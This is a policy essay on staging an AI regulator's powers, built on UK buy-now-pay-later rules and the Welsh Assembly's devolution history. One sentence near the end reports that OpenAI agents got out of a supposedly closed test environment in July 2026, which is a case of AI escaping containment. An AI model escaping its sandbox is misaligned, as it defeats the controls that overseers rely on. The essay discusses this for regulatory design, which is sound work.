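| 14 July 2025 | The Treasury makes the order |
| 11 February 2026 | The FCA publishes its final rules |
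| 15 July 2026 | Regulation begins |

The whole process took more than five years and five months. Parliamentary approval took eight weeks, or about 3%. Writing the FCA's rules and giving lenders time to prepare took another year. The remaining four years and three months, nearly four-fifths of the total, passed before the Treasury asked Parliament for approval.

The government used some of that time well, deciding which kinds of credit to include and what to require of lenders. But ministers missed their own target of consulting on draft legislation by the end of 2022, as City AM's *UK Treasury under fire for delays to buy-now pay-later regulations* reported. They had planned for regulation to start in 2024, according to Clifford Chance's *A new UK regulated world for Buy-Now, Pay-Later (BNPL) products* (2025). In February 2024, ten months after the second consultation closed, a minister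 in the Lords still offered no date and talked about not "unduly inhibiting access" to useful products (Parallel Parliament, 2024). An election and a change of government followed. No legal procedure required these delays. Ministers had the power to act but had not decided to use it, so a faster procedure in Parliament would have made almost no difference.

The order needed correcting despite four years of preparation. Within four months of making it, the Treasury had to make another, which took effect a month later and exempted traders who sell in people's homes from rules on credit broking when they offer the newly regulated credit (Regulation Tomorrow's *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities etc.) (Amendment)*, 2025). An extendable list has an advantage here, since the same correction to a closed list would have needed an Act.

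The delay also means that agreements shoppers signed before 15 July 2026 stay exempt, as the FCA's *Regulating Buy Now Pay Later (BNPL)* explains. This hardly matters for a loan repaid in a few months, but an AI model can stay in use for years, and its developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. A statute should therefore say whether a newly added power covers models already released.

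### Where a request about AI could get stuck

Suppose an AI regulator has power over three subjects and asks for a fourth, AI systems that do AI research. The request could stall in four places.

The most likely blocker is inside the government. An economics ministry might worry about investment, and a defence ministry might be using such AI systems itself. In the United States, a White House office reviews important draft rules before agencies publish them, so a president who prefers light regulation could hold one back without publicly rejecting it. The officials who have to agree may also know little about the subject. In *Why buy-now pay-later firms are still waiting for regulation three years on*, Mucklejohn and Conchie describe a lender's boss who asked the two officials in charge of the new rules whether they had ever used the product, and found that neither had even downloaded an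 app.

Public consultation comes next. Buy-now-pay-later went through three rounds before the order and a fourth on the FCA's rules. The companies with the most to lose from a rule also know the most about the technology, so officials can't easily tell a serious objection from one meant to delay the rule by another six months.

Legislators could then object, through a veto in the EU or a new law in the United States. British practice suggests that this stage is usually short once a government wants the change.

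Finally, a company could sue. It might argue that the evidence did not meet the statute's test for adding a subject, or that the subject was outside the areas the list may cover. Nobody challenged the Welsh Act's provisions in court, but that process involved two governments, and the same party led both for most of the period. An AI developer with a billion-dollar model at stake would have a much stronger reason to sue, and a judge might suspend the addition until the case ended.

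Even without a lawsuit, AI would change greatly during a request that took 32 months, as the Environment order did. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, estimates a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, the computing needed to match a given model would fall more than a hundredfold in 32 months. Even at a threefold yearly gain, it would fall almost twentyfold.

### Four ways to shorten the wait

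The simplest remedy is a deadline that starts on the day of the request. If the 60-day limit in Wales had started then, UK departments would have had to answer the Environment request in 2007. They would very probably have refused, because the order was wide and they had not finished checking it. But if they had given reasons, Welsh ministers would have learned which parts caused trouble and could have gone ahead with the rest. A deadline leaves less time to find mistakes, so it should apply to the departments but not to the legislature's committees, whose criticism led the two governments to simplify the Environment order before the final votes.

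A deadline also needs a consequence. Ministers set themselves a date for the draft law on buy-now-pay-later, and nothing happened when they missed it.

One possible response is to treat an addition as approved unless someone objects, but in Parliament this would save little time. In November 2025 the Treasury changed another part of the financial list by an order that stood unless Parliament rejected it. UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) (Amendment) Order 2025* shows the procedure ending on 14 January 2026, a little over eight weeks later. The buy-now-pay-later order, which needed votes in favour, took almost exactly as long, but the November order was already law while Parliament considered it. The drawback is that members may never look at an addition, and silence from a busy legislature counts as consent.

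The same rule would do more good inside the government. A request could go to the legislature automatically after 90 days unless a named minister objected in writing. Departments could no longer settle every overlap in private. Legislators would sometimes receive a badly drafted request, but they could at least see it and send it back.

The November order also saves time by letting the FCA set the annual threshold below which certain firms need no authorisation, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Amending the ancillary activities exemption* (2025). The FCA can now change the number without asking the Treasury for another order, whereas the official in the FRONTIER Act could only raise the bill's thresholds. Parliament no longer decides exactly which firms are covered, but it still controls which activity is regulated.

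Requiring the government to publish its reasons for delay would reduce scrutiny the least, and would arguably increase it. The Welsh Act required reasons only for a final refusal. In 2010 the Welsh Affairs Committee asked for a monthly report on every pending order, with an explanation of any delay, so that it could question the ministers responsible. The government had not formally replied by March, and the system ended 14 months later, so there was little time to test the idea. The explanations could also be uninformative. The government could truthfully have said "discussions are continuing" about the Environment order every month for two years, and with an AI regulator it could add that the details were secret. The reports would work better if each one had to name the department causing the delay.

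Only temporary power, of the four remedies, deals with a danger during the wait. The regulator could make rules on the new subject as soon as it asked for the power, and the rules would lapse after, say, six months unless the legislature approved the addition. This gives up the most scrutiny, because the rules bind companies before anyone outside the regulator has agreed that it should have the power. Temporary rules also tend to last. The DEA's temporary listing of fentanyl-related drugs lasted more than seven years. A regulator might also make weak requests just to get six months of power.

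Limits would help. The law could forbid a second request on the same subject within a year, and allow only temporary rules that are easy to undo, such as duties to report or to test. Even then, some effects would outlast the rules. If the town council let its warden ban scooters for one summer while the parks committee decided whether to allow them, the rental company might already have left town by the time the committee voted in October to allow them.

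## Does a list prevent disputes about what a power covers?

The long negotiations over the Environment order produced pages of detail about the limits of the Assembly's new powers. If that detail prevented later disputes, the wait was at least partly worthwhile. A similarly detailed list for an AI regulator might prevent disputes, since a developer who can see exactly what the regulator may do has less reason to go to court.

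### A pollution law, layer by layer

By February 2010 the Welsh list had so many layers of exceptions that *Consolidated Schedule 5 to the Government of Wales Act 2006* (Oprea, 2010), a 38-page paper for an Assembly committee, used colours to tell them apart. Exceptions are in red, exceptions to exceptions in pink, and exceptions to exceptions to exceptions in green. Yellow marks exceptions within definitions, and blue marks places where a "vacuum" in the meaning might lead to illegality.

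Matter 6.3 in the Environment order gave the Assembly power over "protecting or improving the environment in relation to pollution", followed by five exceptions, including one for the composition of transport fuel and another for oil and gas exploration in parts of the sea. A lawyer checking a proposed law on pollution would also have to read two exceptions that applied to all four environment matters, and three more that covered only pollution and nuisances. One of those three listed seven activities at sea. After the exceptions came separate definitions of "sea" and "relevant territorial waters".

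The general exceptions came next, and they applied to every matter on the list. One was speed limits, so the Assembly almost certainly could not have lowered a speed limit to reduce exhaust fumes. Another was aviation, where the rules had the most layers. Suppose the Assembly had wanted to require planes carrying livestock to contain the animals' waste.

| Layer | What it covers | Could the Assembly legislate? |
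| --- | --- | --- |
| Matter 6.3 | Pollution | Yes |
| Exception | Aviation | No |
| Exception to the exception | Use of aircraft carrying animals, to protect human health | Yes |
| Exception to that | The health of people in the aircraft | No |

The Assembly could therefore have passed the rule to protect people who live near the airport, but not to protect the crew. The lawyer would still have had to check the general restrictions, such as the one on changing a UK minister's functions, and then the exceptions to them in another part of the Schedule.

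### Where the exceptions came from

"Fixed" exceptions applied to one matter or a small group of matters, and "floating" exceptions applied to the whole list. At a hearing in February 2010, transcribed in the National Assembly for Wales' *The Constitutional Affairs Committee* (2010), the drafters explained how both kinds arose. At first they tried to word each matter so that it needed no separate exceptions. But some topics were always going to stay with the UK government, and repeating them under every matter would have made the list very long. The drafters instead put these topics in a table, with the numbers of the matters each one limited. The table soon became cumbersome too, and in November 2009 an order made its exceptions apply to every matter.

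Some exceptions dealt with things that nobody planned to do. One early matter covered transport to school. Because children on islands off the Welsh coast might travel to mainland schools, the Department for Transport wondered whether the Assembly could use this power to legislate on shipping. Welsh officials did not intend to, but the department still got an exception. Huw Davies, who drafted most of the orders, thought such points were "probably pointless". An AI regulator's list would raise similar worries. If it mentioned the security of data centres, a defence ministry would want to know whether that included its own.

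A member of the Assembly's committee remarked that the Environment order was three pages long when it left Cardiff and eight when it came back from Whitehall. In October 2009 the House of Lords Constitution Committee called the order "perilously close to the borderline of what is constitutionally acceptable", in a passage that the Welsh Affairs Committee quotes. The Lords were worried about the rule of law, which depends on people being able to find out what the law is. The layers described above remained after the two governments had simplified the order.

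The drafters defended the list. Stephen Laws, whose office drafts the UK government's bills, gave it "high marks for clarity and certainty, but lower marks for immediate readability". Thomas Watkin, his counterpart in Cardiff, argued that simple wording with uncertain limits would cause more confusion than complicated wording with exact ones. He added that someone challenging a Measure would need to check only the matter behind it, not the whole Schedule. These are reasonable arguments, but the last is weaker because a challenger would also have to check the list's general exceptions, which applied whichever matter the Measure relied on.

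Nigel Rendell, who worked for both drafting offices, described a more useful test. If a department wanted to transfer four things but hold back a fifth, and this made the draft very complicated, he would ask whether holding back the fifth was worth it. If the department insisted, he would draft the complicated version. Ministers who want a simple list for an AI regulator will have to give up some of their exceptions, because a drafter cannot remove the complexity those exceptions create.

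### Two attempts at housing

The first draft of the housing order required a minister's consent to abolish the Right to Buy. The UK government dropped that draft after a parliamentary committee doubted that it was lawful. According to the Wales Office, the committee objected to sub-delegation, which is when a body that has been given a power hands part of it to somebody else.

An AI regulator's list could have the same problem. Suppose ministers disagree about "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, and compromise on an entry that lets the regulator make rules about them with the Treasury's consent. If the statute says only that officials may add subjects, a company could argue that they have no power to add one with a minister's veto attached. The legislature can prevent this argument by stating in the statute whether additions may carry conditions. The 2006 Act required a minister's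 consent for some Measures, but that was safe because Parliament had written the condition.

The second attempt gave the Assembly more power in simpler words. Rhodri Morgan, a former First Minister, recalled at the February hearing that the UK housing department had proposed widening the order. He said the original request would have left a messy dividing line. The new matters included "Social housing providers" and "Homelessness", and in Oprea none of the seven has an exception of its own. The Welsh Affairs Committee thought the order was arguably much wider than the one on the environment, but much simpler.

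The committee explained that an order written for a particular policy must define that policy's exact boundaries, which takes many words. Someone asking for a whole subject can often use a boundary that already exists. The subject also matters, because pollution involves European law and the work of many more departments than social housing does. Even so, the housing order is good evidence that a wider entry can be clearer than a narrow one.

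### The Byelaws Bill

The broad subjects that replaced the old list in May 2011 also had exceptions. Before a Bill became law, the UK government's Attorney General or the Welsh government's Counsel General could ask the Supreme Court whether it was within the Assembly's powers. They could also refer Measures under the old list, but according to the Wales Office they never did. Under the new list, the Attorney General referred the first Bill the Assembly passed.

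A 2012 Welsh Assembly Bill let councils make certain byelaws, on subjects such as rubbish, mortuaries and public baths, without asking a minister to confirm them. In *Local Government Byelaws (Wales) Bill 2012*, Lord Neuberger (2012) records that everyone agreed the Bill was about local government, which was on the Assembly's list of powers. The dispute was about a separate restriction, which barred the Assembly from removing a UK minister's existing function without consent unless the removal was "incidental to, or consequential on" something else in the Bill. Both Welsh ministers and the Secretary of State could confirm these byelaws. The Secretary of State was willing to give up that function for the byelaws named in the Bill, but objected to a clause that let Welsh ministers add others.

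The court looked at what the change would do in practice. The Bill would have been pointless if byelaws still needed the Secretary of State's approval after Welsh ministers had given up their own role. Apparently, only Welsh ministers had confirmed such byelaws since 1999. In November 2012 the five judges unanimously upheld both clauses, but they read the second narrowly, so that Welsh ministers could add other byelaws only where the loss to a UK minister was equally minor. Neuberger noted that this was close to what the Secretary of State had been prepared to accept all along.

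The case is poor evidence against broad subjects, because nobody disagreed about the subject. Under the old list, the restriction on ministers' functions had no exemption for incidental changes, so the Assembly would have needed the Secretary of State's consent. That veto made the older rule clearer, because it left the Assembly nothing to argue about in court.

### Farm wages and silent subjects

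The second referral was a real dispute about what a listed subject covered. An Agricultural Wages Board had set minimum pay for farm workers in England and Wales for decades. The UK Parliament abolished it in 2013 as part of a drive to cut red tape, and the Assembly passed a Bill to keep a similar system for the 13,300 agricultural workers in Wales. The Assembly relied on its power over "agriculture", but the Attorney General argued that the Bill was really about employment and industrial relations.

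The 2006 Act neither gave employment to the Assembly nor listed it as an exception, which made it a "silent subject". The Act did list occupational pensions as an exception, and Lords Reed and Thomas (2014), in *Agricultural Sector (Wales) Bill*, took this as a sign that Parliament had not meant to withhold employment as a whole.

The judges took their test from section 108 of the Act. A court decides whether a provision relates to a listed subject by looking at the provision's purpose, taking into account its effects. An earlier Scottish case had established that a "loose or consequential" connection is not enough. The judges decided that "agriculture" meant the whole industry, not just growing crops and raising animals. They cited the old red meat order, which referred to marketing and services, as an example of the same broad meaning. The law on farm wages was meant to support that industry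 and would directly affect it.

The judges accepted that the Bill was also about employment, but held that this did not make it invalid. If a Bill "fairly and realistically" relates to a listed subject and no exception applies, it is valid even if it also relates to a subject the legislation does not mention. The Attorney General wanted the court to identify the Bill's "real" subject. The judges thought this would in effect add exceptions that Parliament had not written and make the Assembly's powers uncertain. All five upheld the Bill in July 2014.

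The two governments had already written to each other in autumn 2005 about whether the subject of agriculture should specifically mention the wages board. The Attorney General tried to use those letters in court, but the judges refused to admit them because nobody had shown them to Parliament. Ministers who use private letters to settle what an AI regulator's power covers should assume that a court will ignore the letters.

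The case could not have arisen under the old list, because the only agricultural matter on it was red meat, and the Assembly would plainly have had no power to protect farm workers' wages. A narrow list can avoid a dispute by leaving a gap in the powers it grants.

### The Asbestos Bill

In November 2013 the Assembly passed a Bill to recover the cost of treating people with diseases caused by asbestos. Anyone who paid compensation to a victim, typically the victim's former employer, would also have to pay for the victim's treatment by the National Health Service (NHS) in Wales. The employer's insurer would have to cover this charge even if the policy was decades old and excluded it.

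The Counsel General, Huckle (2015), explained in *Referral of the Recovery of Medical Costs for Asbestos Diseases (Wales) Bill* that he had believed the Bill was lawful but referred it anyway. It was the first referral by a Counsel General, according to Brick Court Chambers' *First reference to the Supreme Court by Counsel General for Wales* (2015).

The Assembly relied on its power over the "organisation and funding of national health service", so the judges had to decide whether "funding" included making employers and insurers pay. Lord Mance (2015), in *Recovery of Medical Costs for Asbestos Diseases (Wales) Bill*, read the phrase alongside the other health subjects on the list, such as preventing disease and setting standards of care, and inferred that "funding" was closely tied to how the service was organised and delivered care. He also noted that NHS treatment has always been free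 unless a statute expressly allows a charge.

In February 2015 the court ruled that the Bill was outside the Assembly's powers and, as Out-Law's *Supreme Court* reports, that it breached the property rights of companies and their insurers. *Case Comment* (Davidson, 2015) describes the judgment as unanimous, with two judges agreeing for narrower reasons, while Brick Court Chambers counts it as three to two. The Law Gazette reports that the Assembly's Presiding Officer responded by calling for "greater clarity" about its powers. Parliament later replaced the list with a reserved powers model.

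Of the three cases, this one best supports narrow lists. Under the old system, the Assembly would probably have had to ask for a specific power to charge insurers, and the insurers could have objected before anyone wrote the Bill. Instead, the Assembly spent time on a law that never took effect.

### A security rule that is also about jobs and trade

Suppose a statute lets an AI regulator make rules about "the security of frontier models" and does not mention employment or trade. The regulator drafts two rules to prevent the theft of model weights. The first requires staff with access to the weights to pass a background check, and the second bars developers from sending weights to a data centre abroad unless it has certain protections. A developer objects that the first rule is employment law and the second is trade law.

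Under the approach in the farm wages case, a court would very probably uphold both rules, because their purpose is to prevent theft, they directly affect security, and the statute has no exception for employment or trade. The developer may be right about how a textbook would classify the rules, but that would not make them invalid.

Other rules would be harder to defend. If the regulator set a minimum salary for security engineers because well-paid staff are harder to bribe, a court would want to see some evidence of bribery. If it made developers buy their servers from domestic manufacturers, a court might suspect that security was an excuse. Reed and Thomas looked for the Bill's purpose in the consultation that led to it. An AI regulator should therefore publish its reasons when it consults on a rule, because they will be much less convincing if they first appear after a company sues.

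If the statute excepts "regulation of international trade", as the Welsh list did, the rule on foreign data centres is much more vulnerable to challenge, because a rule that falls within an exception is invalid even if it also relates to security. The developer would have a weak argument if the statute didn't mention trade, but with the exception it might win. If legislators only want to stop the regulator from setting tariffs, they should except only tariffs.

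A narrower grant might not end the dispute. If the statute covered only "the physical protection of model weights", it would be doubtful from the start whether that included the background check, since a dishonest engineer can copy the weights without breaking into anything.

No court would have to follow the Welsh approach when reading an AI statute. Under the doctrines that limit agencies' powers, American judges might decide that a regulator has no authority over subjects that the statute does not mention. A legislature could write the Welsh test into the statute by saying that a rule with a listed purpose is valid even if it also affects those subjects.

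### Twenty-two Measures and no referrals

The absence of referrals under the old list is weak evidence that the list prevented disputes. The Assembly passed only 22 Measures. If each had a one-in-ten chance of being referred to the Supreme Court, independently of the others, the chance of no referrals would be 0.9²², or about 10%. Politics also played a part, because Labour led both governments until May 2010 and ministers in the same party have good reason to settle their differences privately. All three referrals came after the Conservatives took office in London, and the farm wages case began when the two governments chose opposite policies.

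The Assembly's power to pass a Measure could be doubtful even if nobody challenged it. The Assembly imposed a levy under the red meat matter, although that matter does not mention one. In the asbestos case, the Counsel General cited the levy to show that courts should read the Assembly's powers generously. Mance replied that, because nobody had challenged the Measure, no court had ruled on whether the Assembly was entitled to pass it.

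Officials also had many disputes about what a power covered under the old system, such as the worry about school transport and shipping, but they had them before the Assembly got the power. The court cases were quicker than the slowest of these negotiations. The judgment on the farm wages Bill came just under a year after the Assembly's vote, and the judgment on the Asbestos Bill came less than 15 months after, compared with 32 months for the Environment order. Anyone with a similar question later can also use a judgment to understand the law, whereas the negotiations in Whitehall were secret.

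Scotland's experience suggests that broad powers don't necessarily invite disputes. Its parliament has a reserved powers model, which covers far more than the Welsh list did. Lord Hope, who wrote a separate judgment in the byelaws case, observed that the Scottish Parliament had passed many Bills since 1999 without a single referral. He thought Wales was different probably because the UK had transferred power to it more cautiously, which made the division of functions between ministers a sensitive issue there.

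Private companies, however, did challenge Scottish laws. Imperial Tobacco took a case about the Scottish Parliament's powers to the Supreme Court in 2012 and lost. That is a closer parallel for an AI regulator, because companies would bring most of the challenges to its rules. Unlike the Counsel General, who referred a Bill he thought was lawful to get an answer, a company sues to win and may benefit from the delay even if it loses.

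The insurers' trade association joined the asbestos case and argued in writing that the Bill was outside the listed subjects. The Counsel General's written case had not covered this point, and the insurers won on it. An AI developer's lawyers would go through a regulator's list just as carefully, and a list with 38 pages of exceptions would give them many points to dispute. A short list of broad subjects would give them fewer, though they could still argue about a word like "funding".

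Legislators could also copy two features of the Welsh system that make such disputes less damaging. One is the early referral. If a court can rule on a doubtful regulation before it takes effect, companies won't spend money complying with an invalid rule. A rule dealing with an urgent danger would have to apply while the court decides, since a year is too long to wait. The other is a section of the 2006 Act that requires courts to read a doubtful provision narrowly enough to be lawful, if its words allow that. Neuberger gave this section as a second reason for upholding the clause on adding byelaws. If an AI statute had a similar section, courts could uphold a rule that went slightly too far by reading it more narrowly.

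## Does widening in steps keep the legislature in control?

A legislature that is unsure how far to trust a new body can grant it a few powers first and more later. The UK Parliament did this in Wales. It replaced the list of narrow matters with a list of broad subjects in 2011, and replaced that in 2018 with a list of the powers reserved to Parliament. If widening in steps keeps a legislature in control, Parliament should have been able to learn from each step before taking the next, and to take powers back if it changed its mind.

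### The vote of March 2011

In February 2010, 53 Assembly members voted for a referendum, 13 more than needed. Both Houses of Parliament approved the arrangements that November, and the referendum took place on 3 March 2011. The question on the ballot paper was whether the Assembly should gain the power to make laws on everything in its 20 subject areas.

The vote was 517,132 yes to 297,380 no, or 63.49% to 36.51%. Of the 22 council areas, only Monmouthshire voted no, by 320 votes. Turnout was 35.63%, so fewer than one in four registered voters voted yes, but the 2006 Act set no minimum turnout. The new powers took effect on 5 May, the day of the next Assembly election.

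### From a list of powers to a list of limits

Later that year the UK government set up a commission to consider what should come next. It is usually called the Silk Commission after its chair, Paul Silk, a former clerk of the Assembly. Its first report, in 2012, dealt with tax and borrowing. Its second, in March 2014, recommended reserved powers, under which the statute would list only the subjects Parliament kept for itself.

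The government accepted the model and published a draft Bill in October 2015. The Wales Office began the list of reserved subjects by asking UK departments what they believed to be reserved, according to *House of Lords Constitution Committee reports on Wales Bill* (Elliott and Tierney, 2016). A department has little reason to leave anything off such a list. The Lords committee, which Elliott and Tierney advise, found no clear rationale for the resulting list. Parliament passed the Wales Act early in 2017, and the new model took effect on 1 April 2018 (Senedd Research, *New powers model comes into force*, 2018).

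Until then, the Assembly still had to ask for small additions to its powers, although broad subjects made such requests rarer. In November 2014, Welsh ministers sought an order to let the Assembly amend a single section of the 2006 Act, on sustainable development, as Alys Thomas of the Assembly's research service explained.

The reserved powers model is still in force in 2026. The Assembly took the name Senedd in 2020 and grew from 60 to 96 members at the election of May 2026. The Senedd's *Reserved powers model for Wales* lists employment, immigration, electricity and medicines among the reserved subjects.

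### Powers that Parliament took back

Orders under the first list could remove matters as well as add them, but the notes to Schedule 5 of the *Government of Wales Act 2006* record cuts to the wording and no removal of a whole matter. A reader could conclude from this history that powers only grow.

Orders could narrow the Assembly's powers less visibly, through the exceptions. From November 2009, every exception applied to the whole list, so a new one could limit powers the Assembly already had. The Wales Office records that the Environment order, made three months later, also added exceptions under economic development. To get the power it had requested over waste and pollution, the Assembly had to accept new limits that applied to its other powers.

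Parliament would have needed an Act to remove a matter against the Assembly's wishes, because the Assembly had to approve every order first. That veto is reasonable for an elected body, but a regulator should not be able to block the removal of its own powers.

The biggest reduction came with the 2017 Act, which was supposed to be a step forward, because it changed how the law treats overlapping subjects. The Supreme Court had decided in the farm wages case that, under the broad list, a law that fairly related to a listed subject was valid even if it also concerned one the statute did not mention. Under reserved powers, a law that relates to a reserved subject is invalid, whatever else it relates to.

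*The Wales Bill* (Jones, Richards and Thomas, 2016), a briefing by the Assembly's lawyers and research service, gives the example of a law on care workers' pay and hours, which might aim to stop employers from rewarding staff who cut visits short. The Assembly could have relied on its power over social welfare to pass this law under the broad list, but the law's connection with employment would have made it invalid under the Bill. The table gives this and other examples, based on the Bill as it stood in September 2016.

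| Possible Welsh law | Listed subject that supported it | Under the Bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay and hours of care workers | Social welfare | Outside the Assembly's powers |
| A ban on streaming indecent images of children | Protection and well-being of children | Outside |
| Control of dangerous dogs | Animal health and welfare, among others | Outside |
| Carrying knives in schools | Education, among others | Probably outside |
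| Dog fouling, noise and Japanese knotweed | Environment | Doubtful |

Parliament amended the Bill before passing it, so the final Act may not match every row, but employment stayed on the reserved list.

Others thought the change was small or welcome. Law Wales' *Wales Act 2017* explains that the reserved subjects largely mirror the old list of powers, so little changed in practice. The UK Government's *New powers model for Wales comes into force on 1 April 2018* emphasised a clearer boundary and new powers over elections, transport and the environment. The Act did add powers, and the two lists may well look alike, but the losses came from overlaps between subjects, which comparing the lists would not reveal. Anyone who converts an AI regulator's list of powers into a list of exclusions should test the new wording on actual rules, such as one requiring background checks for staff who handle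 model weights.

Senedd Research's *Not a “lasting and durable settlement”* (2016) reports an Assembly committee's complaint that the Bill did not reflect the 2011 referendum. Parliament had required a referendum before it would widen the Assembly's powers, but it could narrow them with an ordinary Act. The Assembly still voted to accept the Bill in January 2017, as part of a package that included powers it wanted.

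The Assembly also used its old powers before it lost them. Welsh ministers introduced a Bill to exempt Wales's public services from parts of a UK law on trade unions, although industrial relations would soon be reserved to the UK Parliament. The Institute of Welsh Affairs' *The Wales Act fails its first test* (2017) reports that a Welsh minister called a UK government letter about the Bill a "direct threat" to Wales's ability to make laws. The Assembly passed the Bill in July 2017, more than eight months before the new model began. A regulator that knows it will lose a power on a certain date may also rush to make rules before then.

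### A power that stays but matters less

The UK Internal Market Act 2020 limited the effect of Welsh laws but mostly did not change what the Senedd could legislate on. If a company may lawfully sell goods in the part of the UK where it makes or imports them, it may generally sell them elsewhere in the UK without meeting local rules on their contents or labelling. Suppose Wales bans the sale of plastic plates and England does not. The Welsh ban would be valid, but it would mainly restrict Welsh producers, because a factory in Bristol could still sell its plates in Wales while a factory in Cardiff could not.

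UK ministers can exempt goods from this principle, and in 2022 they exempted several single-use plastics. The Act also added one subject, the control of harmful subsidies, to the reserved list. The Senedd refused its consent, but Parliament passed the Act anyway, three years after writing into law that it would "not normally" legislate on devolved matters without that consent.

A legislature could similarly make its AI regulator accept any model that a foreign regulator had approved. The AI regulator would keep every subject on its list, but developers could get approval from the most lenient country.

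Parliament therefore kept its legal control over Wales throughout, and used it. Under the first list, the Secretary of State could also block an individual Welsh law, called a Measure, on grounds such as harm to England's water supply or to national security, and either House of Parliament could cancel the block. Nobody used this power, but Parliament kept a version of it for the second stage. A legislature worried about a few bad rules could likewise give an AI regulator authority over broad subjects and keep a veto over individual rules.

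### A trial, or a path already chosen?

Parliament drafted the second stage in 2006, before the Assembly had passed any Measures. In June 2007, weeks after the first stage began, the two parties forming the Welsh government agreed to "proceed to a successful outcome" in a referendum by May 2011. The monarch had made only six of the 15 orders when the Assembly voted to request that referendum on replacing the order system, and made the other nine afterwards.

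The second stage even influenced the first. In 2009 the two governments made the exceptions apply to the whole of the first list, following the approach Parliament had already taken in drafting the second list.

Some learning did take place. The All Wales Convention studied how the orders were working before it recommended the broad list, and the 2010 update added the powers the Assembly had since gained. Voters could also have said no, in which case the Secretary of State planned to review the system of orders. But no legal condition for the second stage depended on how well the first had gone. The first stage was mainly a political compromise between people who wanted full law-making powers at once and people who would accept them only gradually.

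A legislature that intends to start an AI regulator on a short list "and see how it goes" should therefore write down what it will look for. Otherwise each later step will depend on who is in office at the time, and there may be many. Elliott and Tierney worried that powers so easy to redesign might never get past the experimental phase. In *The Wales Act*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Kellam expected more "constitutional churn" after 2018. Repeated redesign would deprive AI companies of much of the certainty that a list is supposed to provide.

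### What a regulator can offer instead of votes

The Assembly's Presiding Officer said after the referendum that voters had "placed their trust in us" (National Assembly for Wales' *Wales votes ‘yes’ in referendum* (2011)). A regulator has no mandate from voters, so its case for more power has to rest on the danger it wants to address and on how well it has used its existing powers.

A new danger can be a good reason to widen a regulator's powers even when the regulator's record is a good reason not to. Suppose the danger falls outside the powers of a regulator that has missed every deadline for two years. If the legislature insists on a good record before widening those powers, the public goes unprotected because officials were slow. It would be better for the legislature to choose which subjects must be regulated according to the danger, and to deal with a bad record by replacing the head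 of the regulator, adding supervision or giving the new subject to another body.

The regulator's performance is also hard to measure. A year without accidents might be due to effective rules or to luck. If reported incidents rise, models may have become more dangerous, or the regulator may only have persuaded companies to report them honestly.

### Substitutes for a referendum

A legislature could use one or more of four procedures to decide whether to widen a regulator's powers. The procedures differ most in what happens if the legislature doesn't act, which is often the case when it is busy.

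| Procedure | If the legislature does nothing | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new vote | The powers stay narrow | Delay |
| A second stage written in advance, with a trigger | The powers widen once the conditions hold | Disputes about whether they do |
| An independent review | Nothing changes | The government can ignore it |
| Expiry unless renewed | The powers end | A useful power can lapse by accident |

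A new vote in Congress is the closest substitute for a referendum, because elected representatives make the decision and can consider the latest evidence. Congress could promise in advance to vote quickly, with a fixed deadline and no amendments, but the president could still veto the result.

A trigger works best when nobody can dispute whether it has been met. In 1984 Congress told the EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous wastes by a series of dates, and banned companies from burying any waste that still lacked a standard after May 1990. The agency met the final deadline. Congress used this trigger to prevent inaction, but the same technique could widen a regulator's authority by bringing a second list of powers into effect. American courts have long accepted laws that take effect when an official finds that a stated fact is true.

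Independent reviews have less force. The Silk Commission also recommended giving Wales control of policing and youth justice, and the UK government declined. A review is more useful if the legislature must vote on its recommendations by a set date.

An expiry clause can end powers that most legislators want to keep, or let powers continue with little scrutiny. In July 2023, a US agency lost its power to inspect security at high-risk chemical plants because the law behind it expired. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend the law, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Two years later, Congress had still not restored the programme. Under Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020, the Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep the Act's temporary powers. In September 2020, members had 90 minutes to debate the powers and could only keep or reject them all together. They kept them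 by 330 votes to 24.

The chemical plants are the more worrying example for an AI regulator. Under the nine-year limit in ARI's blueprint, one determined senator might be able to remove every federal safety standard for frontier models. The automatic renewal of the European Commission's power over Annex III avoids accidental lapses, but makes it easy for legislators never to review that power. A compromise would be to let the regulator's power to make new rules expire while the existing rules stay in force for another two years. That would give legislators a reason to act without suddenly freeing companies from the rules.

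### A two-stage grant for an AI regulator

Suppose a legislature passes one Act with two lists of subjects on which the regulator may make rules. The first covers developers' safety plans, incident reports, the security of model weights, and the tests a developer must run before releasing a model. The second is broader and covers the development, testing and use of frontier models, but only for rules that protect people from death, injury or large-scale damage. It would include how companies isolate models during tests, which the first list leaves out.

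The legislature, not the regulator, appoints an independent panel to decide whether the conditions for widening hold.

| Change | Condition | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full widening | Within 12 months, two reported incidents or one government test reveal a serious danger that no rule under the first list could address, and the regulator has issued every compulsory rule no more than 90 days late | The second list takes effect after 60 days unless the legislature stops it |
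| Temporary widening | The danger is there, but the regulator's rules are later than that | The regulator gains the relevant broad subject for 12 months, and the legislature must vote on whether it keeps it |
| Narrowing | Within three years, courts strike down two of the regulator's rules for going beyond its powers | The regulator goes back to the first list; its other rules stay in force |
| Expiry | Seven years pass after the second list takes effect | The second list ends unless the legislature renews it; existing rules last two more years |

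The condition about government tests is there because the first incident might be a disaster. Without it, the regulator could gain power only after something had gone wrong twice.

The two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 show how this might work. In both, models got out of a supposedly closed environment, so the panel could have found a danger that the first list did not cover. If the panel had taken a month to decide, a regulator that met its deadline would have had the second list by about the end of October, while one that missed it would have had temporary power over testing. Either would have been far quicker than the Environment order, but still too late for the break-ins themselves.

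### The case against it

The condition for narrowing is the weakest part. Suppose companies challenge ten of the regulator's rules in three years, and a careful regulator has a one-in-ten chance of losing each case, independently of the others. Its chance of losing at least two is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 26%

A careless regulator, with a one-in-five chance of losing each case, would still avoid a second loss 38% of the time. The condition would therefore punish careful regulators fairly often and miss many careless ones. Companies could also make a second loss more likely by suing more often. With 20 challenges, the careful regulator's chance of losing at least twice rises to 61%. The regulator might respond by writing only rules that companies are unlikely to challenge.

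The legislature could fix much of this by requiring a vote after two defeats instead of an automatic loss of power. Members could then consider whether the regulator had abused its position or merely lost two close cases.

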